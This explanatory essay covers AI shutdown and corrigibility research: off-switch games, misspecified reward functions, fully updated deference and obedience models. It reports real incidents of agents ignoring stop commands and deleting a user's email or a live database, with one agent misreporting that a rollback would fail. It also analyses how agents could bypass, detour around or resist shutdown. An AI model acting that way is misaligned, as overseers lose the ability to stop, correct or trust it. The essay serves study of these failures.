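# Safety mechanisms that do not rely on the accuracy of a system's internal predictions

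## What does it mean for a safety mechanism not to rely on a system's predictions?

An AI safety mechanism lets people stop, correct or limit an AI system. Examples include off switches, rules that make a system ask before it acts, and people who watch its work. Some mechanisms work only while the system has a roughly correct picture of the world and the people in it, while others keep working when that picture is wrong. The distinction matters because a wrong picture is a common reason for wanting to stop a system. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists errors in a system's beliefs, objective and behavior as the reasons corrective instruction is necessary. Researchers have mostly studied the question through off switches, because stopping a system is about the simplest way to correct it.

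Suppose two robots clear out garages, and each has a button on its back. Pressing the first robot's button sends a message to its planning software, which infers that the owner has probably seen something wrong with what the robot is about to do. The robot stops because the software concludes that stopping will probably serve the owner better than going on. Pressing the second robot's button opens a relay that cuts the power to the motors, whatever the software infers from the press.

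The inferring robot comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). It reasons roughly that if the owner lets the plan go ahead, the plan must be good, and if the owner stops it, the plan must have been bad and stopping is a gain. Either way, the robot has no reason to interfere with the button. This reasoning holds only if the robot is aiming at what the owner wants, is unsure what that is, and believes that the owner presses the button for reasons connected with what the owner wants.

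The relay also has requirements, but none of them depends on the robot's predictions at the moment the button is pressed. Its contacts must not have welded shut, the motor current must still run through it, and somebody has to press the button. Cutting the power must also be safe, which isn't guaranteed. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, warns in its technical manual of energy stored in a robot's springs, capacitors and pressurized cylinders, and of arms that drop when a hydraulic line loses pressure.

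### Beliefs, rewards and misspecification

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its world model is the part that predicts what will happen, including the effects of the agent's actions. Its beliefs are whatever the world model and its probability estimates represent as true. Calling these beliefs does not imply that the agent is conscious. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, suggests that readers who object to machines "knowing" things can picture an agent that acts as if it knew them. A reward function, or utility function, is a rule that scores outcomes, and the agent tries to get a high score.

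The inferring robot is an example of value learning. Its designers leave it unsure what people want, and it learns this from what they do and say. Suppose it has picked up an old box. Its prior (the probabilities it starts with) is 95% that the owner wants the box gone and 5% that the owner wants to keep it. Throwing out an unwanted box scores 1, throwing out a wanted one scores −10, and stopping scores 0. Throwing the box out therefore scores 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 on average, so the robot heads for the trash.

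The owner presses the button. According to the robot's model, owners press nine times in ten when a robot is about to discard something they want, and one time in ten, by mistake, when they don't want it. The robot's posterior, its probability after seeing the press, that the owner wants the box rises from 5% to (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 32%. Discarding the box is now worth about −2.5, so the robot stops.

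If the robot's prior that anyone could want an old box is exactly zero, no number of presses will change it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. The robot treats each press as another mistake and keeps walking to the trash. It also keeps walking if it has its original prior but assumes that owners press at random, because a press then carries no information and the value stays at 0.45.

These are cases of misspecification, which is an error in the reward function, the prior, the list of actions or the world model that the system's own learning cannot correct. A robot that starts with a wrong estimate of 5% has a case of ordinary ignorance, because it can correct the estimate by learning. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which examines a formal version of value learning, gives other examples of misspecification, such as a reward function with a sign error and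 a program that treats two different actions as the same one. The relay robot's motors would still stop if the robot had any of these faults.

### Ignored, bypassed and unused stops

A false belief can defeat a stop at three different points, and a mechanism that holds at one of them may fail at another.

A stop is *ignored* when someone gives the signal and it has no effect. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, connected an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. The agent had worked properly on a small trial inbox, but on the real one it began rapidly deleting messages (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports that it continued despite repeated commands to stop. According to Windows Central's *Meta's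 safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the task filled the agent's context window, the stretch of text a language model can work from at one time, and Yue's instruction was lost when the software compressed that text to make room.

The agent was therefore working from a false record of what its user had asked for. This explains the deletions, but it doesn't obviously explain why the agent kept running after later stop commands, and one user's report of one incident isn't enough to establish the reason. Killing the processes on the computer that hosted the agent did stop it. This is a hard override, a stop that a separate component carries out regardless of what action the system has chosen. The relay is another example.

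A stop is *bypassed* when the system has avoided, blocked or removed the mechanism before anyone uses it. Hard overrides are vulnerable to this because a system's beliefs can lead it to disable the override, even though they cannot change what a working override does. The relay robot, sorting through the garage, might mistake its own relay box for junk and unplug it, even if it had no goal of avoiding being stopped. Carey describes a similar case, in which a system finds that the parts of its shutdown button would be slightly more useful for something else. A system may also have created subagents (other programs or machines) that keep running after it stops, which is partly why Carey and Everitt's formal model separates an agent's decision to obey from the event of shutting down.

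A stop goes *unused* when it works but people do not learn that they should use it. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data. He thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known what recovery options existed.

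A rollback is a repair, but the same thing can happen with a shutdown. An agent that sincerely but wrongly reports that all is well will keep its overseer from shutting it down about as effectively as one that lies. Carey and Everitt call a human overseer *vigilant* if the overseer requests shutdown whenever the available information suggests that continuing is worse than stopping. Much of that information may come from the system itself, and neither garage robot has a built-in safeguard against this dependence.

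### The shutdown problem

Thornley's example of a system that is easy to stop is MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero has no representation of being shut down by people and no means of preventing it, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. Thornley contrasts it with an imagined agent called Robot, which knows about its off switch and can interfere with it. Robot also has a goal, which partly determines whether it stops.

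The shutdown problem is how to build agents that are as capable as Robot but can still be stopped. Thornley sets three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, it does not try to cause or prevent a press, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last condition the problem would be trivial, because an object that does nothing, such as a brick, meets the first two.

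Thornley took the problem from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who stated it as five desiderata for an agent's utility function:

1. It gives the agent reason to shut down once someone has pressed the button.
2. It gives no reason to stop people from pressing.
3. It gives no reason for the agent to press the button itself, or to get someone else to.
4. It gives reason to build subagents and successors only if those obey shutdown commands as well.
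5. In everything else, the agent pursues its normal goal.

The third item matters because an agent might get a very high score for being shut down. If it cannot reach the button, it might do something harmful so that its programmers press it. Soares and colleagues also point out that "shut down" is hard to define once a system is doing much in the world. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it suddenly stopped controlling the heavy machinery.

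Soares and colleagues treat shutdown as a small model of a wider property, corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists correction and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Soares and colleagues had no utility function that met all five of their desiderata. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a reason: no single reward function can satisfy five such criteria across a broad class of settings, including ones where the agent can tamper with its own reward. The paper instead uses several separate rewards in a strict order of priority.

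The five desiderata only partly cover the three points of failure. The first deals with stops that the agent ignores, and the second and fourth deal with stops that it bypasses. The second also forbids tricking people into leaving the button alone. But all five concern what the agent has reason to do by its own estimates. Thornley states explicitly that the probabilities in the later model are the agent's beliefs, not objective chances. An agent could therefore satisfy all five and still unplug a relay it mistook for junk, or unknowingly give its owner false information that kept the owner from acting.

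### Why a system might resist by default

The standard argument that capable agents will resist shutdown does not assume they have a survival instinct. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Stephen Omohundro describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that compares futures by expected wins will rank those in which it is unplugged very low, and will have a reason to prevent the unplugging in order to win at chess. Soares and colleagues hold that almost any utility function gives an agent some incentive of this kind. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing how AI models respond to shutdown requests, still cites the argument as the reason to expect the problem to be hard.

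Researchers still disagree about how strong the default is. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which itself relies on the standard argument, reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that such an agent is biased toward keeping its desires and keeping its options open, but is no more likely than not to favor its own survival. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the related claim that most goals make power useful, but thinks it may predict little about an agent whose final goals are unknown. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

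Thorstad (2026) makes the most direct challenge in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent may have many goals, including respect for human wishes, so showing that survival serves one goal does not show that it serves the whole set. Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent prefers from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. A dog that would rather eat something it found on the street may still drop it on command. An urgent request to stop gives an AI agent evidence that continuing risks something terrible, and an agent that takes this evidence into account will often prefer to shut down. Thorstad concludes that arguments for catastrophic risk need further assumptions, such as that future agents will be badly confused about human preferences or indifferent to them, and that anyone who relies on such assumptions should defend them.

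That seems fair as a point about how likely a catastrophe is, but it is less useful for choosing how to stop a system. Thorstad's agent shuts down because it draws the right conclusion from a request, so it is another case of the inferring robot. People would most need to stop the confused agent, the one Thorstad wants to see argued for, however rare it proves to be.

### A matter of degree

Every mechanism depends on some assumptions. Carey says that any button works only if some part of the system is working, and prefers that part to be a small module whose code people can verify. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, makes a similar point about one proposed shutdown design, which works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope with the move to a safe state. "Does not rely on predictions" is therefore shorthand for a mechanism that needs few of the system's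 beliefs to be true, and whose other requirements people can check without trusting the system.

The garage robots differ greatly by that measure. The owner can test the relay any morning by pressing the button and watching the arm, and OSHA's checklist has inspectors confirm that nobody has disabled or removed a safeguard. If pressing the button halts the inferring robot, the owner learns that it stops for this box, given its present beliefs, but learns little about whether it would stop for the next box, or if someone had entered the wrong prior. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which models a later version of the inferring robot's situation, assumes that the human and the robot both know the same prior, and concedes that this is unlikely in practice.

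The comparison changes as systems become more capable, because the relay also works only if the robot hasn't bypassed it. That is a safe assumption for MuZero. But Thornley suggests that a more powerful agent might, among other things, disable its off switch, copy itself to new servers, make threats or block access to its power source. Pressing the button every morning is a much weaker test against such an agent, because whether the relay is still in the circuit when it is needed may depend on what the agent has predicted about it.

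## When does uncertainty about human wishes lead a system to accept being switched off?

A robot that can unplug its own relay won't necessarily do so. The best-known account of why it might not is the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which is also the source of the inferring garage robot.

### The off-switch game

The robot has an action in mind, such as throwing out a box. The action has some value U to the human, which may be negative. The robot moves first and has three options:

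- *Act*, which bypasses the human and yields U.
- *Switch itself off*, which yields 0.
- *Defer*, which means telling the human what it would like to do and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Suppose the human is rational, meaning that they let the robot act exactly when U is at least zero. Deferring then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. If the robot doesn't defer, it can either act or switch itself off, and the better of these has expected value max(E[U], 0).

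Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as E[U] and at least as large as 0:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring to a rational human is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The robot's incentive to keep its off switch working is the difference between the expected value of deferring and that of its best alternative.

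For example, if an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, acting has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to the human has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

A little uncertainty can be enough to make a robot defer to a person. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers an assistant, Rob, that is deciding whether to book a hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 90, so it is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. This small gain is enough for Rob to ask first if Alice is rational and asking has no downside.

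*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) is one of several later extensions of the game. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game, a more general model of value learning, and allows for preferences that leave some options unranked.

### Overconfidence and human error

Now suppose that the true probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.4, but the robot believes they are 0.99 and 0.01. Suppose also that the human makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, in either direction, and that the robot knows this. The robot values acting at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 and deferring at 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 20, or about 9.4, so it acts. Under the true probabilities, acting is worth −2 and deferring is worth 5.3.

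| Robot's probability that the action is good | Human error rate | Acting looks worth | Deferring looks worth | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | −2 | 6 | Defer |
| 0.6 | 5% | −2 | 5.3 | Defer |
| 0.99 | 0% | 9.7 | 9.9 | Defer |
| 0.99 | 5% | 9.7 | 9.4 | Act |

In this example, the result fails only if the robot is overconfident and the human makes mistakes. Overconfidence makes the robot far less tolerant of those mistakes. With accurate beliefs, the robot would defer until the human was wrong about 43% of the time, and beyond that it would switch itself off. The overconfident robot stops deferring once the human is wrong 2% of the time, and then it acts.

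*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) reduces the robot's choice to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each of those two cases. The robot prefers acting to deferring when it expects mistaken stops to lose more value than correct stops would save. The overconfident robot expects mistaken stops to lose 0.99 × 0.05 × 10 ≈ 0.5 and correct stops to save 0.01 × 0.95 × 20 ≈ 0.2, so it prefers to act.

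The five numbers are enough only if the human is as likely to misjudge a large stake as a small one, which people often aren't. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also objects that Wängberg and colleagues represent an irrational human as someone who tries to get the worst outcome. It instead models a person who chooses almost at random between options of similar value but reliably picks the better one when the difference is large.

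Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used a similar model of error. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′ is its slope, which measures how closely the human's choices follow the action's value. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the overruling carries information. This gain shrinks toward zero as the robot becomes certain of U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overruling came at random. A robot that is certain of U therefore gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses by deferring to an imperfect one.

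Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *The Veto Variable* cites later work by Milli and colleagues, who found that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows instructions literally. But an overconfident robot with a competent adult on board does the same calculation as the car with the toddler, because it assigns high confidence to its own plan and calculates that the passenger might make a mistake.

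The human's answer can also mislead a robot even when the human has made no mistake. Neth points out that Rob might mishear Alice, or Alice might be lying, perhaps even to herself. If Rob thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that the answer doesn't match what Alice wants, booking without asking has the higher expected value. For any error rate above zero, there is some level of confidence at which Rob stops asking. Designers could try to make Rob ignore the possibility of misleading answers, but Neth doubts that anyone would use an assistant with such a poor model of people for important work.

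In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Adding more uncertainty made it defer more but accomplish less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't fix overconfidence just by making the robot very uncertain. Setting the uncertainty correctly requires a good prior over human preferences. Neth thinks such a prior is presumably as hard to specify as the correct reward function, which the off-switch game was meant to avoid having to specify.

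### Repeated tasks and costly questions

The theorem covers a single decision, after which the game ends. A robot that has more work ahead gives up all of it by switching off. Suppose the garage robot has a thirty-day job. On the first day it proposes throwing out some boxes, and the owner tells it to switch off. The robot concludes that throwing them out is a bad idea, but it still thinks sweeping the floor is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 a day to the owner. If it stays on, asks tomorrow whether to sweep, and sweeps only if the owner says yes, it can expect 0.5 × 29 = 14.5 from the rest of the job. Switching off is worth 0, so it stays on.

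The robot didn't switch off when told to, but this failure is fairly mild because it leaves the boxes alone and does nothing until it has asked again. One fix is to give the owner separate commands for "don't do that" and "switch off." If the owner chooses "switch off," the robot can infer that nothing else it might propose would be worth staying on for.

The repair works only if the robot believes that the owner can judge possible month-long plans. People find long plans harder to judge than single actions, so the robot has reason to expect more errors from the owner, which weakens its incentive to obey. It could instead ask about one small step at a time, but it would then have to ask many questions.

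The theorem doesn't account for the time the human spends answering questions. If each question reduces the payoff by c, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)] − c. In the earlier example, the robot with accurate beliefs would accept a reduction of up to 6 to consult a perfect human, while the overconfident robot would accept at most 0.2 to consult the same human.

A robot that asked before lifting every jar would be close to useless, so any practical design has to let it take some actions without asking. In the off-switch game, acting without asking and disabling the switch are the same move, because both bypass the human. But in practice, a robot that acts without asking may still stop if someone presses the button halfway through the task, provided that its designers haven't made it ignore the button whenever it skips the question.

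### When the human and the system know different things

In the original game, the human knows U and everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that the robot may bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant has obtained some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The human can't see which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

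| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which averages (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. This averages (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, because the human can now infer from being asked that the code is modern. One drawback is that on version 2.0 the assistant runs legacy code that the human would have stopped had they known what it was.

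Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can defer less to a human who has more information. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks a human who can see only the first digit of the version number. If the human can see the whole number, the assistant asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 because the pair can now avoid the one disastrous combination and run the code in every other case. They can do this only if the assistant doesn't always ask.

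Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, or if it can tell the human everything it has observed. But when communication is limited, expanding it can make the assistant defer less. In one of their constructions, an assistant that always defers almost never does so once it is allowed one additional message.

These policies maximize the human's payoff in the model, but Garber and colleagues argue that they can still be failures because the model's payoffs may leave out some of what the human cares about. The payoffs can also be wrong. If running legacy code on version 2.0 had a payoff of -5 instead of -1, the policy that had seemed optimal would average 0.75, while refusing all legacy code would average 1.25. The human would have no chance to correct the error beforehand, because the assistant runs legacy code without asking.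 How often real tasks have this structure is unknown, and Garber and colleagues leave the question open.

A system can also fail to ask because it correctly predicts the human's response. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. Grabbing an item from the shelf at high speed would be worth −840 on average, mostly because the stack would probably fall into the aisle. On a sound shelf, the same grab is worth 430. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so they would value the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and let the robot continue. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing the decision, so the robot grabs the item without asking.

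Every belief the robot acts on here is true. It does harm partly because Tong gives it only two options, to proceed or to ask, whereas the robot in the original game could also switch itself off. Tong proposes that the operator treat a question as a credible warning and halt the robot. In the example, this policy is better by 96 on average than one in which the robot never asks.

### What the system expects of its own reasoning

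Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision-maker foreseeably worse off. Good's theorem applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain that they will update by conditionalization, the rule the garage robot used to get from its prior to its posterior. Neth doubts that real AI agents will meet these conditions.

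Designers may have good reasons to build agents that don't maximize expected utility. They might want a cautious agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or one that uses a range of probabilities when the evidence is too limited to justify a single probability. Both kinds of agent sometimes turn down free information. The cautious agent does so because it gives more weight to the risk of misleading evidence than an expected-utility maximizer would.

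Exact conditionalization is also computationally intractable in general, so real systems will at best approximate it. An advanced system would presumably know this and assign some probability to handling new evidence badly. Neth argues that however small this probability is, there is some situation in which the system must refuse to learn in order to maximize expected utility. Rob might reasonably not ask Alice about the hotel if it expected to draw the wrong conclusion from her reply.

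How much this matters depends on how the stop works. Neth notes that if Alice's answer takes effect automatically, the stop works even if Rob processes the answer incorrectly. Rob may still refuse to defer, because the answer itself might be misleading. If Rob instead hears the answer and then decides what to do, the risk of a misleading answer gives it no reason to avoid listening, since it can ignore what it hears. With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, listening and then choosing is worth 40 to Rob, the same as booking outright, because Rob would book whatever Alice said. Binding itself to the answer is worth slightly less than 40, so Rob can value information about Alice's wishes and still be unwilling to obey them.

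Neth argues that even if refusals are rare, a single one could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and that nobody has given good reason to think they will be rare. This seems a sound objection to calling such systems provably safe, but it doesn't show that refusals will be common. The earlier arithmetic suggests that they would be concentrated among confident systems. For example, the robot that thought its action had a 60% chance of being good would have deferred to a human who was wrong a third of the time.

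### Fully updated deference

All of these arguments assume the robot is uncertain, but uncertainty usually shrinks as a system learns. Arbital's widely cited essay *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this undermines the whole approach. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the essay as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, to CHAI, the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, who co-created the off-switch game.

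Suppose an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is correct, and that humans know which. It starts optimizing the first, but when it sees its programmers walking toward the shutdown button, it concludes that the first was wrong and that the other two are equally likely. For illustration, say the AI scores 10 if it optimizes the correct function, 0 if it optimizes a wrong one, and 3 if it compromises. Humans left to themselves score 6, because they know what they want but are less capable. Picking one of the remaining two functions at random scores 5 on average, so the AI does best by shutting down and leaving matters to the humans.

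This holds only while the AI has no better way to find out what people want. Arbital adds an option worth nearly 10, in which the AI avoids shutdown, studies people until it knows which function is correct, and then optimizes that function. The prospect of learning later gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown now, even if it has learned nothing yet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their model, where the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. They write that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

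Making the AI believe that it can't learn the correct utility function by watching people would not keep it deferring to them. The AI defers only because it believes that what people do reflects that function, and if that is true, watching them is informative. If its uncertainty has nothing to do with human behavior, it has no reason to defer. It will eventually average over whatever it cannot resolve and behave like an AI with a fixed goal.

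An AI that no longer defers to people may do little harm if it has learned exactly what they want, but it is dangerous if it has finished learning and is still wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. It is uncertain about the color and has every reason to ask about it, but nothing people tell it about colors will make it reconsider the paperclips.

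Defenders of value learning reply that the argument isn't a strong objection to their approach. They say the AI in the three-function example gives zero probability to what humans actually want, which any advocate of value learning would agree makes the approach fail. If the true utility function is among the candidates, an AI that resists shutdown is either right that people would be better off with it running or mistaken, and more capable systems should make fewer mistakes of this kind. On this view, fully updated deference is mostly a combination of two familiar problems, a bad prior and commercial pressure to build systems that are effective rather than well calibrated.

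Critics of this reply accept much of it. Uncertainty could work if designers had a learning procedure that reached the right conclusion about human values given unlimited data. But many researchers think writing such a procedure is among the hardest parts of alignment, and they became interested in corrigibility because it seemed to offer safety without one. They expect the AI's prior to be wrong in some respect, or expect that no amount of data on human behavior will settle what people value. They conclude that designers still need to get value learning right, even if the AI is uncertain about human wishes. Making the AI more capable may not help either, because it would use the same faulty prior to judge what counts as a mistake about human values.

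Even in a simple case, preference data can be insufficient for a robot to decide whether to defer. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, a robot learns a cook's taste in risotto from comparisons between recipes. The comparisons show which recipes the cook prefers, but not by how much. The robot needs the strength of those preferences to decide whether to defer, since it has to weigh a possible gain of 10 against a possible loss of 20.

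Neither side's argument rules out value learning as a temporary measure. A system that still has much to learn may have plenty of reason to defer, and research on how people make decisions might improve quickly enough to keep its prior adequate. But the reply isn't enough to defend the off switch, because it assumes that the prior includes the truth and so doesn't cover misspecified systems like the ones Carey describes.

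## What happens to the off switch when the system's model is wrong?

Carey studies the misspecified case using small games in which a programmer has made a mistake that the system cannot discover. In each game, Carey tests whether a human who gives the best possible orders can still expect a net gain.

### A sign error in one system out of ten

The games use abstract actions, but the first could describe a garage robot that can either sweep the floor or clear a shelf. Sweeping is worth 1 to the owner. Clearing the shelf is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 1 if the shelf holds something irreplaceable and 0 if it holds only junk. Both values of θ are equally likely, and only the owner knows which is correct.

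Nine out of ten robots have this reward function. In the tenth, a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so the robot's reward for clearing the shelf is 2 + 52θ. The robot's model doesn't include the possibility of an error in its reward function.

| | Clear a shelf of junk (θ = 0) | Clear a shelf with something irreplaceable (θ = 1) | Sweep the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | −50 | 1 |
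| Faulty robot's score | 2 | 54 | 1 |

The owner gives an order, and the robot then decides what to do. The robot assumes that owners order the better action more than 99% of the time and otherwise choose at random. A correctly built robot that is ordered to sweep concludes that θ is almost certainly 1, and sweeps.

The faulty robot clears the shelf whatever the owner says. It scores clearing above sweeping for both values of θ, so it takes any order to sweep as a slip. A slip is equally likely whether θ is 0 or 1, so the robot learns nothing about θ from the order and still values the shelf at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 54 = 28.

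A faulty robot meets an irreplaceable object 5% of the time. The loss of 50 in those cases lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The owner can't make up for this because no outcome is worth more than 2. Even with the best possible orders, the game is worth 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 2 − 2.5 = −1.05.

Now suppose the owner can also tell the robot to stop after it has set off for the shelf but before it has touched anything. Stopping is worth 0. The nine robots in ten that are built correctly would obey. The faulty one, which is the one that needs to be stopped, compares 0 with 28, treats the order as another slip, and carries on, so the game is still worth −1.05.

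Carey chose these numbers, and they show only that such a failure is possible. If about 6% of robots were faulty, an owner with the same payoffs and no button would break even.

Sign errors do happen, though. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes one from training an early language model on human ratings. A bug reversed both the reward and a penalty that normally keeps a model's text close to ordinary language, so the output stayed fluent instead of turning into gibberish. OpenAI had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text. With the reward reversed, the scores that should have discouraged such text reinforced it, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else.

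GPT-2 could not have resisted being stopped, but the researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished. OpenAI suggests that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers halt a production line, could have allowed any rater to stop the run.

### A hard override and a way around it

Carey next makes the stop order a hard override, while the robot makes its other decisions as before. The owner can then do well by ordering the robot to sweep and stopping it if it heads for the shelf anyway. Correctly built robots sweep and faulty ones stop, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

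The owner can do better by also using what they know about the shelf. They can let every robot clear a shelf of junk, and give the stop order only to faulty robots heading toward something irreplaceable. The game is then worth 1.45, which is the earlier −1.05 without the loss of 2.5.

The override makes the result depend more on the owner's judgment. But if the owner gave the right first order and then made the wrong decision about stopping 10% of the time, in either direction, the game would still be worth 1.1. It would break even at an error rate of about 41%.

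The game has a negative expected value again if there is a second route to the shelf that avoids the place where the stop order works. The faulty robot's model includes the override and owners who occasionally give the wrong order. In that model, going past the button carries a small risk of a mistaken stop, so the robot takes the second route to avoid it.

The robot has little reason to take the detour. If it puts the chance of a mistaken stop at 0.3%, its expected loss from going past the button is only about 0.003 × 28, or 0.08, so a detour that loses more than that would not be worth taking.

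But the incentive is small only because the robot wrongly thinks that the owner wants the shelf cleared, and better predictions about people would make this robot harder to stop. Suppose it kept its faulty reward function but correctly predicted that the owner would stop it whenever the shelf held something irreplaceable. The route past the button would then be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, so the robot would accept a penalty of up to 27 to avoid that route.

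Carey tries two repairs to the reward function. The first gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, but correctly built robots then shut down too, and the game's value is 0. The second, utility indifference, gives the robot just enough reward to offset what it expects to lose by stopping. In a simple version, this works if the detour leaves the robot slightly worse off but fails if the detour leaves it slightly better off.

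### Checking the model against human orders

Another approach is to have the robot detect that its own model is wrong. Carey adapted the games from a model by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017). Their paper, *Should Robots be Obedient?*, examines when a robot should follow a person's orders and when it should act on its own estimate of what the person wants.

In their model, each action has features, such as how fast or how noisy it is, and its value to the human is a weighted sum of them. The robot knows the features and learns the weights from the human's orders. The human tends to order good actions but sometimes makes mistakes, and bad mistakes are rarer than slight ones.

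Milli and colleagues define the robot's *autonomy advantage* as the average extra reward it earns by doing what it thinks best instead of what the human orders. If its model is correct, a robot that acts on the average of its posterior never has a negative advantage. The advantage is zero only if the robot ends up obeying every order, which is the best policy exactly when the human never makes mistakes. If the human does make mistakes, the robot can use what it has learned from many orders to recognize a bad one. In the long run it obeys only the orders that are best, so a designer who insists on complete obedience gives up some performance.

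Obedience can be the better policy when the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose a robot's model includes only speed, and the robot can take a fast, a medium or a slow route. The owner keeps ordering the medium route because it avoids a room where a baby is sleeping. In the robot's model, the best route is the fast one if the owner likes speed and the slow one if the owner dislikes it. The medium route is never the single best choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake however often the owner repeats it.

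In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some earned less than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the true model and still earned more than the fully obedient robot. Designers who aren't sure which features matter therefore do better to include too many than too few.

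The robot may also be wrong about how often people make mistakes. This can change what the optimal robot does, because it affects how much the robot relies on its prior. A simpler robot ignores the prior and ranks actions using the weights that best explain its orders. If it misjudges how error-prone people are, all the weights grow or shrink in proportion, so the ranking stays the same. The optimal robot is still better if its model is right.

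Milli and colleagues also use the simpler robot to detect missing features. Given only one order, it can nearly always find some weights that make the order sensible, provided that its model includes the right features. Their check works as follows:

1. For a trial period, the robot obeys every order.
2. For each order, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to choose the same action.
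3. If too few of its choices match the orders, its model is probably missing something, and it obeys all later orders. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimates.

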